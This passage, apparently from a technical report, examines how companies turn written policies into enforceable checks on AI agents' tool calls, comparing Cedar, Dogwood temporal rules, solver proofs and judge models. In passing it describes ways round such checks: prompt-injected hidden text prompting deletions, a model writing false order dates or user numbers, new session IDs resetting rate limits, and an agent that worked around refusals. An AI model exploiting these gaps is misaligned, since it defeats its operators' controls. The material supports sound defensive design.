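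Some of the guarantees are also weaker than they appear. Six of the 16 airline tools gained an extra argument for the guardrail to check. For example, `cancel_ticket` normally takes only a ticket number, but the guarded version also takes a user number, which must match the ticket's owner. The model fills in the user number, so a confused or manipulated agent could enter the owner's number and pass the check, unless something ties that number to the login, as the retailer's rules do.

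### Agents with open-ended tools

All five benchmarks with general verifiable rules test domain-specific agents, which have a fixed job and a short list of tools. Someone can work out what could go wrong with each of 16 airline tools. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules. Hong and colleagues conclude that risk-averse businesses should favour domain-specific agents, which seems reasonable, but they didn't test how well the same checks would work on an agent with a command line.

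In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents and found 1,361 statements that require, forbid or set conditions on an action. Software could observe compliance with 83% of them, for example by inspecting a file or a command. This looks better than Hong's 74%, but only 26.4% of the observable statements spelled out everything a rule would need. "Never push to main directly" is complete, but "Run the full test suite before committing" leaves out the test command, which differs between projects. A ban on updating dependencies without approval is also incomplete, because it depends on what the user has approved so far.

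Rules about earlier events were also more common, at 16% of the statements, whereas only 5 of Hong's 93 enforceable requirements needed temporal logic or information flow. Coding agents can act through a script they wrote earlier, which a check on tool calls may not detect. Zheng and colleagues therefore put enforcement in the operating system and let the agent fill in project details, within limits it can't loosen. Their survey supports a system they built themselves, and language models did most of the survey's labelling, with people checking a sample of 100 statements.

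Another approach is to write rules about consequences instead of particular tools. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes software in which a model labels each tool by the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and whether the effects reach outsiders. The user's rules then allow or deny calls to tools with those labels, or require the software to ask the user first. The software also asks when no rule fits. But the model labels each tool once rather than labeling each call, so a command line would get the same labels whether it was listing files or deleting a database.

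### What Amazon's translator sets aside

Some policy sentences can't be turned into rules, even for an agent with five well-defined tools. Amazon's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a service that translates written policies into Dogwood, the company's open-source rule language. The service sets aside sentences it can't translate, and Amazon gives four reasons why a sentence might be set aside, using an imaginary bank's customer-service agent as the example.

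Some policy statements aren't about any particular action. The bank's agent should act "in the customer's best financial interest", but that doesn't specify which tool calls to refuse. Amazon would put this duty in the agent's instructions, training and evaluations.

Other policy sentences require a change to the data. If the description of a disputed charge contains a Social Security number, the bank wants the number removed before anyone stores the description. Amazon's engine can only permit or refuse a call, so a separate filter has to remove the number. The closest rule the engine can enforce refuses the whole filing, which protects the number but leaves the customer without a dispute on record until the agent tries again. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), by contrast, describes a policy service that can also return changes to a call's arguments, such as removing an access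 key.

A third reason is that the language lacks a needed condition. "Deny wire transfers on weekends and U.S. federal bank holidays" is precise, but Dogwood has no days of the week or holiday calendar. Amazon recommends looking for a similar rule that the language supports. If there isn't one, the bank could build the calendar into the transfer tool.

Finally, a limit may span several sessions. The bank might allow ten transfers a day across all of a customer's simultaneous sessions, but Amazon's engine checks only the history of one session, so rewording the sentence won't help. The natural place for this limit is the bank's payment system, which handles the transfers from every session, just as Railway's interface was the place to control volume deletions.

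Better products could remove most of these obstacles, but some limits apply to any software that works only by stopping actions. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that such software can enforce a policy only if it can judge each run of a program without comparing it to other possible runs. Every breach must also show up after a finite number of steps, and nothing later can undo it. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, which informally state that no "bad thing" happens.

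Exact control of information flow fails the first condition. Whether an email reveals something about the fraud notes depends partly on what the email would have contained if the notes had been different, and a monitor can check only the actual email. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of a ban on sending anything after reading a file. The retailer's ban on external messages after a confidential read works the same way, which is why it blocked a harmless query to the courier. Schneider warns that stricter substitutes can have significant drawbacks. In the extreme case, a monitor can enforce any policy of this kind by blocking everything.

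Duties with deadlines raise a different problem, because blocking actions can't make a required action happen. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) considers a policy under which every request must lead to a delivery within three units of time. A monitor can detect that time is running out, but it can't stop time from passing, and refusing other actions doesn't produce the delivery. Similarly, refusing an agent's tool calls won't make a company answer a customer's data request within 30 days. That duty needs a queue with a deadline and a person responsible for it.

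### Are most requirements easy?

Hong's 74% leaves out sentences that the researchers judged out of scope. In the airline policy, that was 69 of 120 sentences. Many presumably just gave information, such as what a customer's profile contains. But the researchers also excluded requirements that an agent can't fulfil through its own behaviour, such as a ban on storing personal data persistently. For a privacy officer, that ban is still a duty, and someone has to build it into the database.

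Enforceable requirements can also be hard to implement. Of the 34 enforceable medical requirements, the researchers coded 23, and the benchmark already implemented one. The other ten needed medical knowledge that the researchers didn't have, such as the right dosage units for different drugs. A check on dosage units may take one line of code, but a pharmacist has to supply the table of units it uses.

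A more serious difficulty is that a verifiable rule can still be ambiguous. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) audited the same airline policy and found 15 places where a competent agent could defend more than one action. For example, customers can't change a basic economy flight, but they can upgrade the cabin on any reservation. The policy leaves open whether they can upgrade first and then change the flight. The benchmark's maintainers later revised two tasks that depend on this question, allowing the workaround in one and refusing it in the other.

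Anyone who codes a ban on changing basic economy flights has to decide whether it still applies after the customer upgrades. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls. One check blocks flight changes when a condition named `cabin_is_basic_economy` is true. If the system reads the current cabin, the check will presumably pass once the customer has upgraded. The airline may want this, but the programmer would have decided it without asking.

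Cao argues that complex policies are harder to build into tools. In the benchmark's retail domain, where most actions depend on whether an order is "pending" or "delivered", the tools closed both of the gaps he found. Hong's guardrails show that much of the airline policy can also be written as code. These findings are compatible if the hard part is mostly deciding how to interpret a policy rather than programming it.

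### Benchmark policies and real ones

Real policies probably leave more of these choices open. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) uses return requests built around unclear passages in Amazon's public returns policy, such as the requirement that items be in "unused condition". Four models all reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of 400 scenarios. That figure doesn't describe ordinary returns, because the researchers chose the scenarios for their ambiguity. Some of the disagreement may also be random variation, since even one model often gave different answers when a scenario was repeated. But human annotators also disagreed about which outcomes were plausible. To write a rule for "unused", the company would first have to decide whether trying on a pair of shoes counts as use.

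Corporate handbooks also contain many duties to act. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks governed by handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, which experts had adapted from real policies. Of the 824 criteria for success, 72% required an action and 28% prohibited one. These figures count task criteria rather than handbook sentences, but they suggest that a guardrail that only refuses bad calls would leave much of the work unchecked. Relying on the model for the rest is risky, since the best of 30 configurations met every criterion in only 36.2% of trials.

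### Where the harm lies

Hong and colleagues count every requirement equally, so a rule on fog lights counts as much as one on prescriptions. The actions that are hardest to undo, such as payments, deletions and disclosures to outsiders, usually go through tools, where a codified rule can stop them. But an agent can also cause harm with a message alone. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled. A ban on made-up information is one of the requirements they couldn't enforce in code.

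Harm can also occur when a rule is simple but the agent lacks a fact needed to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains an innocent-looking "Team Reference Sheet" with pay guidance that only HR and managers may see. The rule is easy to apply if the file has a label, but the agent sees none. In 60 risky cases of this kind, each of five models broke the policy 54 to 59 times.

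The high rate is unsurprising because the researchers deliberately hid the deciding facts. Their own enforcement system, which had access to those facts, judged about 93% of the agents' runs correctly, compared with 69% for a filter that checked only content. A company would have to create and maintain labels recording such facts for its own files, which could easily take more work than writing the rules.

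The claim that most requirements are easy to write as rules seems right for domain-specific agents, once someone has defined the terms and supplied the facts. None of these studies measured how much harm could result if the remaining requirements were not met.

### Sorting a one-page policy

A reader with a one-page policy and a list of the agent's tools could sort it as follows.

1. Split the page into single requirements and set aside background information. Keep a separate list of duties for other systems, such as limits on what a database stores.
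2. For each requirement, name a tool call that it would stop. If there isn't one, the requirement may concern what the agent tells people, which needs a response template or a judge model. If it concerns manner, it belongs in the prompt. If it is a duty to act by a deadline, give it to a queue and a named person.
3. Check whether refusing the call would be enough. If the policy requires a change to the data, use a filter or an engine that can rewrite arguments.
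4. List the facts the decision needs and where each comes from. Add missing labels first. If the facts span several sessions, move the check to a system that sees them all.
5. Invent two or three borderline calls and ask the policy's owner to decide them. Include a pair of permitted actions that together achieve something forbidden. For limits, ask whether failed attempts count, over what period, and whether the limit applies per customer or per account.
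6. Make the rule fail closed. In *NOMOS*, a required condition blocks the call when a fact is missing, while a prohibition lets it through.
7. Rank whatever is left by the damage it could do. For the worst items, remove the tool, cap the amount or require a person's approval.

For the retailer, a short policy might sort like this:

| Sentence | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| "We value our customers' trust." | Background |
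| "Refunds over €200 need a manager's approval." | A rule, once the engine can read a record of approvals |
| "Staff-only documents must not go to customers." | A rule, once the documents have labels |
| "Remove card numbers from case notes." | A filter on notes, or a rule that refuses the note |
| "Send each customer at most two offers a week." | The email system, which handles every session |
| "Answer requests for personal data within 30 days." | A queue with a deadline and a named person |
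| "Never promise a delivery date the courier hasn't confirmed." | A template for delivery updates, and a judge model for other messages |
| "Offer compensation where appropriate." | Back to the policy's owner, with a low cap on the amount until they decide |

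## What can a rule language express?

The retailer's policy on refunds over €200 can't become a rule until the engine can read a record of approvals, and some rule languages can't refer to such a record. This is the main difference between the two languages AWS offers for agents. A Cedar rule depends on a single call, so software can prove what a set of rules will allow before anyone uses it. Rules in Dogwood, released in August 2026, can also depend on the agent's earlier calls, but Cedar's proofs don't cover those calls.

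### A refund rule in Cedar

A Cedar rule has an effect, a scope and conditions, to use the terms of *How We Built Cedar* (2024). The effect is permit or forbid. The scope names a principal (who is asking), an action (what they want to do) and a resource (what they want to do it to). The conditions cover everything else. The rule below combines parts of AWS's examples, with the scope simplified, and lets gold-tier customers have refunds of less than $500:

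```
permit (principal, action == "ProcessRefund", resource)
when {
  context.input.refundAmount < 500 &&
  principal.hasTag("customer_tier") &&
  principal.getTag("customer_tier") == "Gold"
};
```

Here the principal is the customer who has logged in, and the action is a call to the refund tool. The rule leaves the resource open, so it applies to any resource. When the agent proposes a $200 refund, the engine finds the rules whose scope matches the call and evaluates their conditions. It allows the call if at least one permit matches and no forbid does. For a request r, with permits P and forbids F:

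allow(r) = (P₁(r) ∨ … ∨ Pₙ(r)) ∧ ¬(F₁(r) ∨ … ∨ Fₘ(r))

Datta and colleagues gave HIPAA much the same form. Permits are alternatives under this formula, which is easy to forget when writing rules. Adding a permit can only widen what the agent may do, and adding a forbid can only narrow it.

The customer's tier comes from the signed login token, so the model can't change it. The model does write the refund amount, but it can't evade the limit by writing a false one, because the tool pays out whatever amount the call contains. The order date is less safe, because AWS's rule against refunds on orders more than 90 days old also takes the date from the call and doesn't compare it with the actual order. If the model wrote last week's date for an order from four months ago, the engine would let the refund through unless the tool checked the date. The user number in Hong's airline guardrails had the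 same weakness. A rule can safely limit an argument that the tool acts on, but an argument that only describes the order needs to be checked against a record.

Missing data can also disable a rule. If a condition produces an error, for example by reading a field that the call doesn't contain, Cedar's engine ignores the whole rule. Ignoring a permit is safe because the call then needs another permit, but ignoring a forbid can let a call through. If a refund request left out the order date, the engine would ignore the 90-day rule and the refund could go ahead. AWS checks rules against the tools' schemas in advance, which catches references to arguments that don't exist. If the date is an optional argument, the rule should forbid the refund unless the date is present and recent, so that a missing date blocks the refund.

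Cedar has no loops, so evaluation always ends, and developers report typical decisions in under a millisecond, according to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*. But Cedar also stores nothing between calls, so if the agent proposes five refunds of $400 for the same gold customer, the rule above permits all five.

### Proving things about every request

Because a Cedar rule depends on one request, software can turn it into a formula about all possible requests and hand it to an SMT solver. This is a program that looks for values that make a formula true, or proves that there are none. Cedar's developers designed the translation to be sound, complete and decidable. In practice, this means that a fault the solver reports is a real one, that it doesn't miss faults of the kind it is checking for, and that an answer always exists for it to find. AWS gives an example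 of each of three common faults:

| Fault | AWS's example | Question for the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible rule | Permit a refund if the tier is Gold and the tier is Platinum | Does any request satisfy the rule? |
| Always-true rule | Permit a bulk discount if the quantity is at least 100, or below 100, or the tier is Platinum | Does any request fail to satisfy the rule? |
| Conflicting pair | Permit refunds under $100 for Gold; forbid refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum | Does any request satisfy the permit without also matching the forbid? |

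In each case the solver proves that the answer is no. The impossible rule probably comes from typing "and" for "or", a slip that AWS says both people and models make. The always-true rule appears to restrict discounts but restricts nothing. In the conflicting pair, each rule is reasonable by itself, but the forbid covers everything the permit allows, so gold customers can never get a refund. AWS runs these checks when someone writes a rule and again when they attach a set of rules to the gateway, which rejects a faulty set with a description of the problem.

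The solver can't detect that someone typed $5,000 where the policy says $500, because both versions are consistent. Only a person with the policy can tell which is right.

Hiding tools from the agent relies on a related technique, partial evaluation, in which the engine works out as much of a rule as it can from incomplete facts. When the agent asks which tools it has, there is no refund amount yet. The rule above would fail for a silver-tier customer whatever the amount, so the gateway can leave the refund tool off the list if no other rule permits refunds. For a gold-tier customer, the result depends on the amount, so the tool stays on the list. Hiding a tool also avoids some refusals that an agent might try to work around, as the agent at PocketOS did.

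Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, gives rule writers more freedom than Cedar does. Its rules can search through any structured data and return a list of reasons instead of a yes or no. That freedom makes it harder to prove anything about every possible request. *Cedar* (2024), written by the language's own developers, compares it with Rego and another open-source language, OpenFGA. The paper reports that Cedar was much faster and its policies at least as readable, though it calls the judgement on readability subjective. A company that already uses Open Policy Agent for its servers may reasonably prefer to keep one language. It could pass Rego a running total of refunds as data, but it would have to build the software that keeps the total.

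### Rules about earlier calls

Dogwood includes that record-keeping in its design. Every Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule, and Dogwood adds a `when temporal` clause that can refer to earlier events in the session. AWS's service records up to three kinds of event for a call: a request event with the arguments, a response event that adds what the tool returned, and an error event if the engine refused the call or the tool failed. The clauses are based on metric first-order temporal logic, which InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* identifies as the language's core. Formulas in this logic can refer to earlier moments ("temporal"), set time limits ("metric"), and compare values such as account numbers across events ("first-order").

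Amazon's imaginary bank has a rule that the agent may not start a transfer unless the caller's identity has been verified for the same account in the previous 15 minutes. With the tool names shortened, the rule is:

```
permit (principal, action == "initiate_transfer", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 15m "verify_identity"::response {
    input.account:   context.input.account,
    output.verified: true
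  }
};
```

`formerly within 15m` looks for a matching event in the last 15 minutes. `input.account` is the account in that earlier event, and `context.input.account` is the account in the proposed transfer. Suppose a caller passes verification for account A at 10:00. The engine permits a transfer from A at 10:14 but not at 10:16, and it refuses a transfer from account B at either time. A failed verification doesn't satisfy the rule, which requires a response with `verified: true`.

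The same technique can fix the order-date rule. An example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. The retailer could likewise require an earlier order lookup that returned the same order number and date. The model would still write the date, but a false date would not match the lookup and would fail the rule.

Some rules add up events instead of looking for one. The bank blocks a transfer if the total over the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000:

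forbid if Σ amount(t) > 50,000, over every transfer request t in the last 12 hours, including the current one

If the agent transfers $30,000 at 09:00 and $15,000 at noon, the engine refuses another $10,000 at 20:00. It would allow the same transfer shortly after 21:00, when the 09:00 transfer is more than 12 hours old. A limit on refunds works the same way, except that the rule counts requests for the same account. The bank allows three an hour, so the engine refuses a fourth within the hour.

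The rule closest to the retailer's combines a condition on the current call with one on the past. Refunds above $500 need a supervisor's approval for that charge within the last 30 minutes:

```
forbid (principal, action == "issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless temporal {
  formerly within 30m "request_approval"::response {
    input.charge_id: context.input.charge_id,
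    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

Matching the charge number prevents an approval for one charge from covering another. But the approval tool takes only a charge number, so the rule can't check whether the supervisor had a particular amount in mind. In AWS's *Temporal policies*, a similar rule for selling shares requires the approval to match both the stock and the number of shares. The bank's rule also allows a second refund on the same charge until the 30 minutes run out. AWS's pattern for single-use approvals permits a transfer only if no other transfer has completed since the latest approval.

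AWS's service can't require approval from two different people, because it counts events without checking who caused them. The open-source version of Dogwood has an operator for counting distinct values, which might make this rule possible.

A rule can also depend on past refusals. AWS gives an example that forbids transfers for three minutes after the engine refuses a balance lookup. Such a rule guards against what an agent might do in response to a refusal, which seems sensible after the PocketOS incident.

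Dogwood attaches conditions to single calls. *Sapien* (2026) instead describes policies that specify whole sequences of calls, where a call may run only if it and the calls before it form the start of an allowed sequence. This applies default deny to the order of actions. It suits a fixed procedure, such as opening an account, but it would probably block many harmless actions when an agent's task is more open-ended.

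### Three transfers at once

Agents often make several calls without waiting for the first to finish. AWS's announcement of Dogwood, as InfoQ reports it, uses this to show how one word can make a limit fail. In its example, a session has a $5,000 cap, and the agent proposes three $2,000 transfers before any has completed.

| Proposed transfer | Total, counting requests | Decision | Total, counting responses | Decision |
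|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $2,000 | Allow | $0 | Allow |
| Second $2,000 | $4,000 | Allow | $0 | Allow |
| Third $2,000 | $6,000 | Refuse | $0 | Allow |

A rule that adds up requests holds the total to $4,000. If the author writes `::response` instead of `::request`, the rule finds no completed transfers and allows all three, for a total of $6,000. Testing the rule with one transfer at a time would probably not reveal the difference.

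If the engine counts requests, two transfers that fail because the bank's system is down still count, and the engine may refuse a third that the policy allows. For a limit on money leaving an account, wrongly refusing a transfer seems better than wrongly allowing one.

AWS's descriptions differ on whether refused calls count too. In Amazon's guide to translating policies, a request event is any attempt, including a refused one. According to *Authoring temporal policies*, the service records a request event "for each authorized request" and an error event for a refusal. Suppose an agent under the $50,000 cap has already moved $30,000. It proposes $25,000, is refused, and then proposes $10,000. If the refused call counts, the total is $65,000 and the engine refuses again. If it doesn't, the total is $40,000 and the transfer goes through. A bank should test how the service counts refused calls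 before relying on the rule.

Some rules have to check for responses rather than requests. One AWS example is a cool-down that forbids a transfer within a minute of the last one. The history already includes the current request, so if the rule checked for `::request`, every transfer would match itself and the engine would refuse them all.

The single-use approval rule also relies on responses, for the same reason, which seems to leave a gap. If the agent proposes two transfers after one approval and neither has completed, the rule permits both. If one approval must never cover two payments, the payment system should enforce that limit.

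### The price of losing the proofs

The cool-down that forbids every transfer is in practice impossible to satisfy, like the rule that requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum. Cedar's analysis would catch the Gold-and-Platinum rule but not the cool-down, because it doesn't support temporal conditions. A rule set that uses temporal conditions can no longer be formally analysed, and InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason.

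Rules about history are hard to analyse because the solver has to consider every possible sequence of calls, of any length, with running totals, instead of one request with a fixed list of fields. For first-order logic in general, no algorithm can always decide whether a formula can be true. Dogwood uses only part of its underlying logic, so some of its rules may be easier to analyse. Checking one actual history is much simpler. *VIGIL* (2026) describes another rule language for agents, in which a monitor sends each decision to a solver as a single query about the run so far. If the run breaks a rule, the solver's answer identifies the call responsible. But checking a run this way can't show in advance that a rule will never permit something.

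Such rules seem easy to get wrong, even in AWS's own examples. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) presents seven rules for an agent that trades for a private bank's clients. One should stop the agent trading when its human adviser has been inactive for 15 minutes, but the published code permits trades only when the adviser has been inactive that long. Another should cap trades at $60,000 per session, but it adds up a cost field from price lookups instead of trades.

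A larger problem is that five of the seven are separate permits for the same trading tool, although the bank wants all the conditions to apply together. A trade needs to satisfy only one permit, so the engine would allow a $15,000 trade under the permit for trades below $25,000, even if the price were out of date, the portfolio belonged to the wrong client and the session had passed its cap. Cedar's three standard checks might not catch any of this even if they covered history, since none of these rules is impossible to satisfy or always true. A tester could find the reversed rule by comparing the engine's decisions with AWS's own table of expected results.

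Writing history rules as forbids avoids much of this. The bank could have one ordinary permit for transfers and a separate rule that forbids them unless a recent verification is on record. All the forbids then apply together. Some of Cedar's guarantees also still hold, because a forbid can only remove permissions. If the solver has proved that the ordinary Cedar rules never allow a refund above $2,500, adding temporal forbids can't change that, but adding a temporal permit could.

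AWS may already be reducing the loss. On 1 December 2026 it announced a preview of Greenlight, a service that drafts rules from plain language and checks them by automated reasoning. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that the service looks for gaps, conflicts and combinations of access that could permit an unintended action. *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), from the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, quotes the analyst Frank Dickson as saying that rules can depend on earlier events and that a solver searches every order of tool calls for a path that breaks one. The search could find a pair of permitted steps, such as upgrading a basic economy ticket and then changing the flight, provided someone had written down that the result was forbidden.

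*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) relays AWS's claim that companies will need to test each rule only once. Dickson is more cautious, noting that the proofs assume tools report their actions accurately, so they don't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value also doesn't cover other spellings, and some checks end without an answer. Greenlight therefore seems to recover part of what was lost with Dogwood, but not the guarantee of an answer that Cedar's design provides.

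### A history the engine can trust

A temporal rule is only as reliable as its record of events. AWS keeps this record for customers of its gateway. The open-source interpreter is meant for trying out the language, and a company that wants to run Dogwood elsewhere has to build the record itself. InfoQ's list of requirements includes trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between customers. Tool calls also often contain personal data. The retailer's log, which is meant to protect customer 4471, would hold another copy of her address. The company therefore needs a policy on how long to keep the record.

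In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested rule monitoring on poor records. They took agent runs that other researchers had recorded for three benchmarks and replayed them through MonPoly, an existing monitor for the logic on which Dogwood draws. The recordings never included timestamps and rarely included approvals, so a rule such as "get approval before a payment" flagged payments whether or not anyone had approved them. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that this kind of monitoring helps only when the record contains a trustworthy history. They ran no live agents, so their study doesn't measure how well the rules would work with a complete log.

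Some facts never appear in the history of tool calls. For example, no earlier call would show that the warehouse has since shipped an order the agent is trying to change. The rule language in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) lets a rule check the current state of the tool's data as well as past calls.

### Where a session begins and ends

Dogwood's rules on AWS apply within a session, and the application decides what a session is by sending an ID with each request. A request without an ID fails if the engine has any temporal rules. A new ID starts an empty history, so AWS warns that a determined caller can get around a rate limit by starting a new session. The model doesn't normally choose the ID. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that when the agent runs on AWS's own runtime, the ID travels inside a signed token that the agent can't alter. An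 agent that can find credentials and send its own requests to the gateway might still be able to choose an ID.

An empty history affects each rule differently. A rule that requires a recent identity check before a transfer fails closed, blocking the transfer until the caller passes a new check. The total counted against the $50,000 cap resets to zero. A ban on contacting outsiders after reading confidential data lapses, even though the model may still have the data in its conversation. The history can be emptied by accident, because adding or changing a temporal rule ends every active session on that engine. When that happens, the safe response for the retailer is to start a new conversation with the model too, so that the fraud notes are removed along with the record that the agent read them.

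An application can also limit a customer to ten transfers a day across simultaneous conversations by giving each customer one fixed session ID, although Amazon describes a limit across simultaneous sessions as out of reach. All of the customer's conversations then share a history, and the limit applies to them together. AWS recommends this for daily budgets, but a new ID for each conversation in most other cases. With a shared history, a single look at the fraud notes would extend the retailer's ban on external messages to all of the customer's conversations for the rest of the day. Sharing a session could also slow down parallel conversations, because the engine authorises only one request at a time per session.

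AWS also sets quotas of 25 temporal rules per engine and three temporal operators per rule, and no condition can look back more than 24 hours. The bank's examples fit within these limits, but a rule allowing one goodwill refund per customer per year would have to look back further. The retailer would need to enforce that rule in the refund system, which keeps its records for longer.

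## When should a model, not code, decide whether a rule is met?

Every rule in the last section can be checked by comparing values, such as a refund amount and a limit. A rule like "do not email unreleased financial results outside the company" is harder to check, because code can't tell whether a paragraph gives the results away. A judge model often can, though it will sometimes be wrong. Using one makes sense when the decision depends on what text means and the company can tolerate some errors. For agents with a fixed job, probably only a minority of requirements call for a judge model, since Hong and colleagues found that code could enforce about three quarters.

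### Two tests for every call

In November 2026 Google was offering a judge of this kind in preview, called "semantic governance policies". A company writes its rules in plain English, and Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* explains that the service never translates them into a rule language. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, a language model reads the rules along with the proposed call, the user's request, the conversation so far and the list of available tools.

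The call must match what the user asked for and comply with every rule that applies. If it fails either test, the service replaces it with a denial and a reason, which the agent can pass on to the user. The first test is aimed at prompt injection, needs no written rules, and is on by default. If a user asks for a summary of their calendar and the agent proposes to send an email, the judge should refuse, even if no rule mentions email.

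*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's main example, a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. The one rule is that, until the earnings release, the agent may send unpublished quarterly results only to people with an example.com address. The rule has no exception for urgent requests, senior requesters or non-disclosure agreements.

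| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email the controller | Allow | It passes both tests |
| Email an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail address | Deny | It breaks the rule |
| Delete the drafts in a Forecasts folder, after the agent has read hidden text telling it to | Deny | The user didn't ask for it |

Code could stop the email to the investor, but only by blocking all external email or by relying on a label that marks the results as unreleased. The deletion is harder to stop with code because the agent has permission to delete drafts, and on another day the user might want these ones gone. A coded rule could require the user to confirm every deletion, which is safer but more tedious.

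Google software engineer Deepti Sehrawat warned on the company's developer blog that verdicts "may vary" because they come from a language model, as Pogorelec reports. Sehrawat recommends starting in dry run mode, in which the judge logs its verdicts but blocks nothing, and keeping other controls in place. The judge also can't look facts up, so it can apply the rule about the earnings release only if someone puts the date in the agent's instructions.

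The judge runs only when the agent proposes a tool call, so it wouldn't stop an agent from telling a customer something false, as Air Canada's chatbot did. It also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, according to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, so the agent has to wait for its model to finish each response.

Google Cloud advises customers to write rules with exact limits, because models handle hard numbers better than words like "reasonable". One of its recommended rules caps account credits at $50. The tool has an argument called `credit_amount`, so code could enforce that cap correctly every time with one comparison. The more exact a prose rule is, the less it needs a model to check it. In a sample log entry from Google, having a model check a single refund used 1,859 tokens, the units of text that models process and vendors charge for.

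### Rules drafted from design documents

Someone still has to write the rules that the judge reads. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, had language models draft them from documents that developers already produce, such as product requirements, technical designs and code. The documents came from two real company applications, one for human resources and one for a security operations centre.

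A model picks out the sentences that set limits and sorts them into a "policy tree" with four categories: inputs the application should accept, inputs it should reject, outputs it may produce and outputs it may not. A second model checks each entry, and the system adds examples from the documents. The system then converts the tree into two prompts, one for a model that classifies inputs and one for a model that checks outputs. A security engineer reviews both prompts before anyone uses them.

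The models drafted the rules poorly. Of the rules that security engineers had written, the best of four models found 53% for HR and 19% for security, and no other model found more than 18% for HR or 6% for security. The engineers deployed both policies after asking for changes that Kholkar and Ahuja describe as minimal.

With the resulting prompts, GPT-4o classified 73% of the HR inputs and 71% of the HR outputs correctly. For the security application, the figures were 70% and 68%. Each test had 100 cases, including deliberate attacks. Kholkar and Ahuja consider this useful as a first line of defence that leaves doubtful cases to people. That seems generous, because they don't report missed violations separately from harmless messages that were blocked, and a company would need to know both. GPT-4o is an old model and a newer one would probably classify more accurately, but even a perfect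 classifier can't enforce a rule that is missing from its prompt.

### Judging a call by the whole conversation

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) used the airline benchmark that Hong and colleagues had studied, but gave its judge much more information. Before the agent makes a change, such as booking or cancelling a flight, the judge reads the proposed call, the airline's policy, the conversation and a checklist for that tool, which a language model wrote from the policy in advance. The booking checklist includes, for example, whether the agent offered insurance and whether the customer agreed to a full summary. The judge marks each item as met or not met, then either passes the call or blocks it and sends the agent a short message saying what is missing.

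The table shows the share of 50 tasks that each agent completed correctly in all four attempts. The coded checks come from ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns a policy into Python.

| Agent | No check | ToolGuard's code | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Nearly all of the judge's gains came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse. With the judge, all three agents got all 24 right in every attempt, up from 18, 23 and 18 without it. The 26 tasks that called for a change showed no clear improvement. In the benchmark's retail and telecom domains, which the researchers tested only with GPT 5.4, the agent got one more task right with the judge, out of 114 in each domain.

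ToolGuard made two of the agents worse, which is odd because Hong and colleagues' coded guardrails raised task success in every comparison. ToolGuard blocked 71–79% of the changes agents attempted, compared with 37–58% for the judge. Its code can't read the conversation, which Kang and colleagues argue is a basic limit of such code. By their count, 29 of the airline's 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on an earlier look-up. Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 42 of 51.

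The two counts are closer than they look. Ten of Kang's 29 requirements need only a look-up in the airline's records, which code can do. For confirmations, Hong used code to ask the customer directly, so the chat didn't need interpreting. A company can often avoid needing a judge by adding a button, but questions such as whether a customer has asked for compensation require a judge that can read the conversation. When Kang and colleagues hid the dialogue from a version of the judge without checklists, the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks that called for a change. With the dialogue, it succeeded in 26%.

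A model that reads the conversation can still misjudge whether a rule is met. In one task, the Gemini judge blocked a change after the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", because the reply wasn't literally "yes". The agent completed that task once in four attempts with the judge, but succeeded every time without it.

The judge added about one cent per task for GPT 5.4, raising the cost of 200 runs from $10.83 to $13.08. The delay is a bigger drawback, as the average task went from 32 to 45 seconds. A typical approved check took 7.9 seconds, while Cedar usually decides in under a millisecond. A smaller judge model cut the check to 2.6 seconds, but the share of tasks completed in all four attempts fell from 58% to 52%.

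### What the judge should believe

In another of Google Cloud's examples, a rule forbids an agent from starting a marketing campaign without a manager's explicit approval. The judge blocks the campaign because the conversation contains no approval. In a second version, the user writes that a vice-president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the campaign. Google presents this as the correct verdict, but any user could falsely claim approval. The Dogwood rule for large refunds was stricter because it checked for a response from an approval tool.

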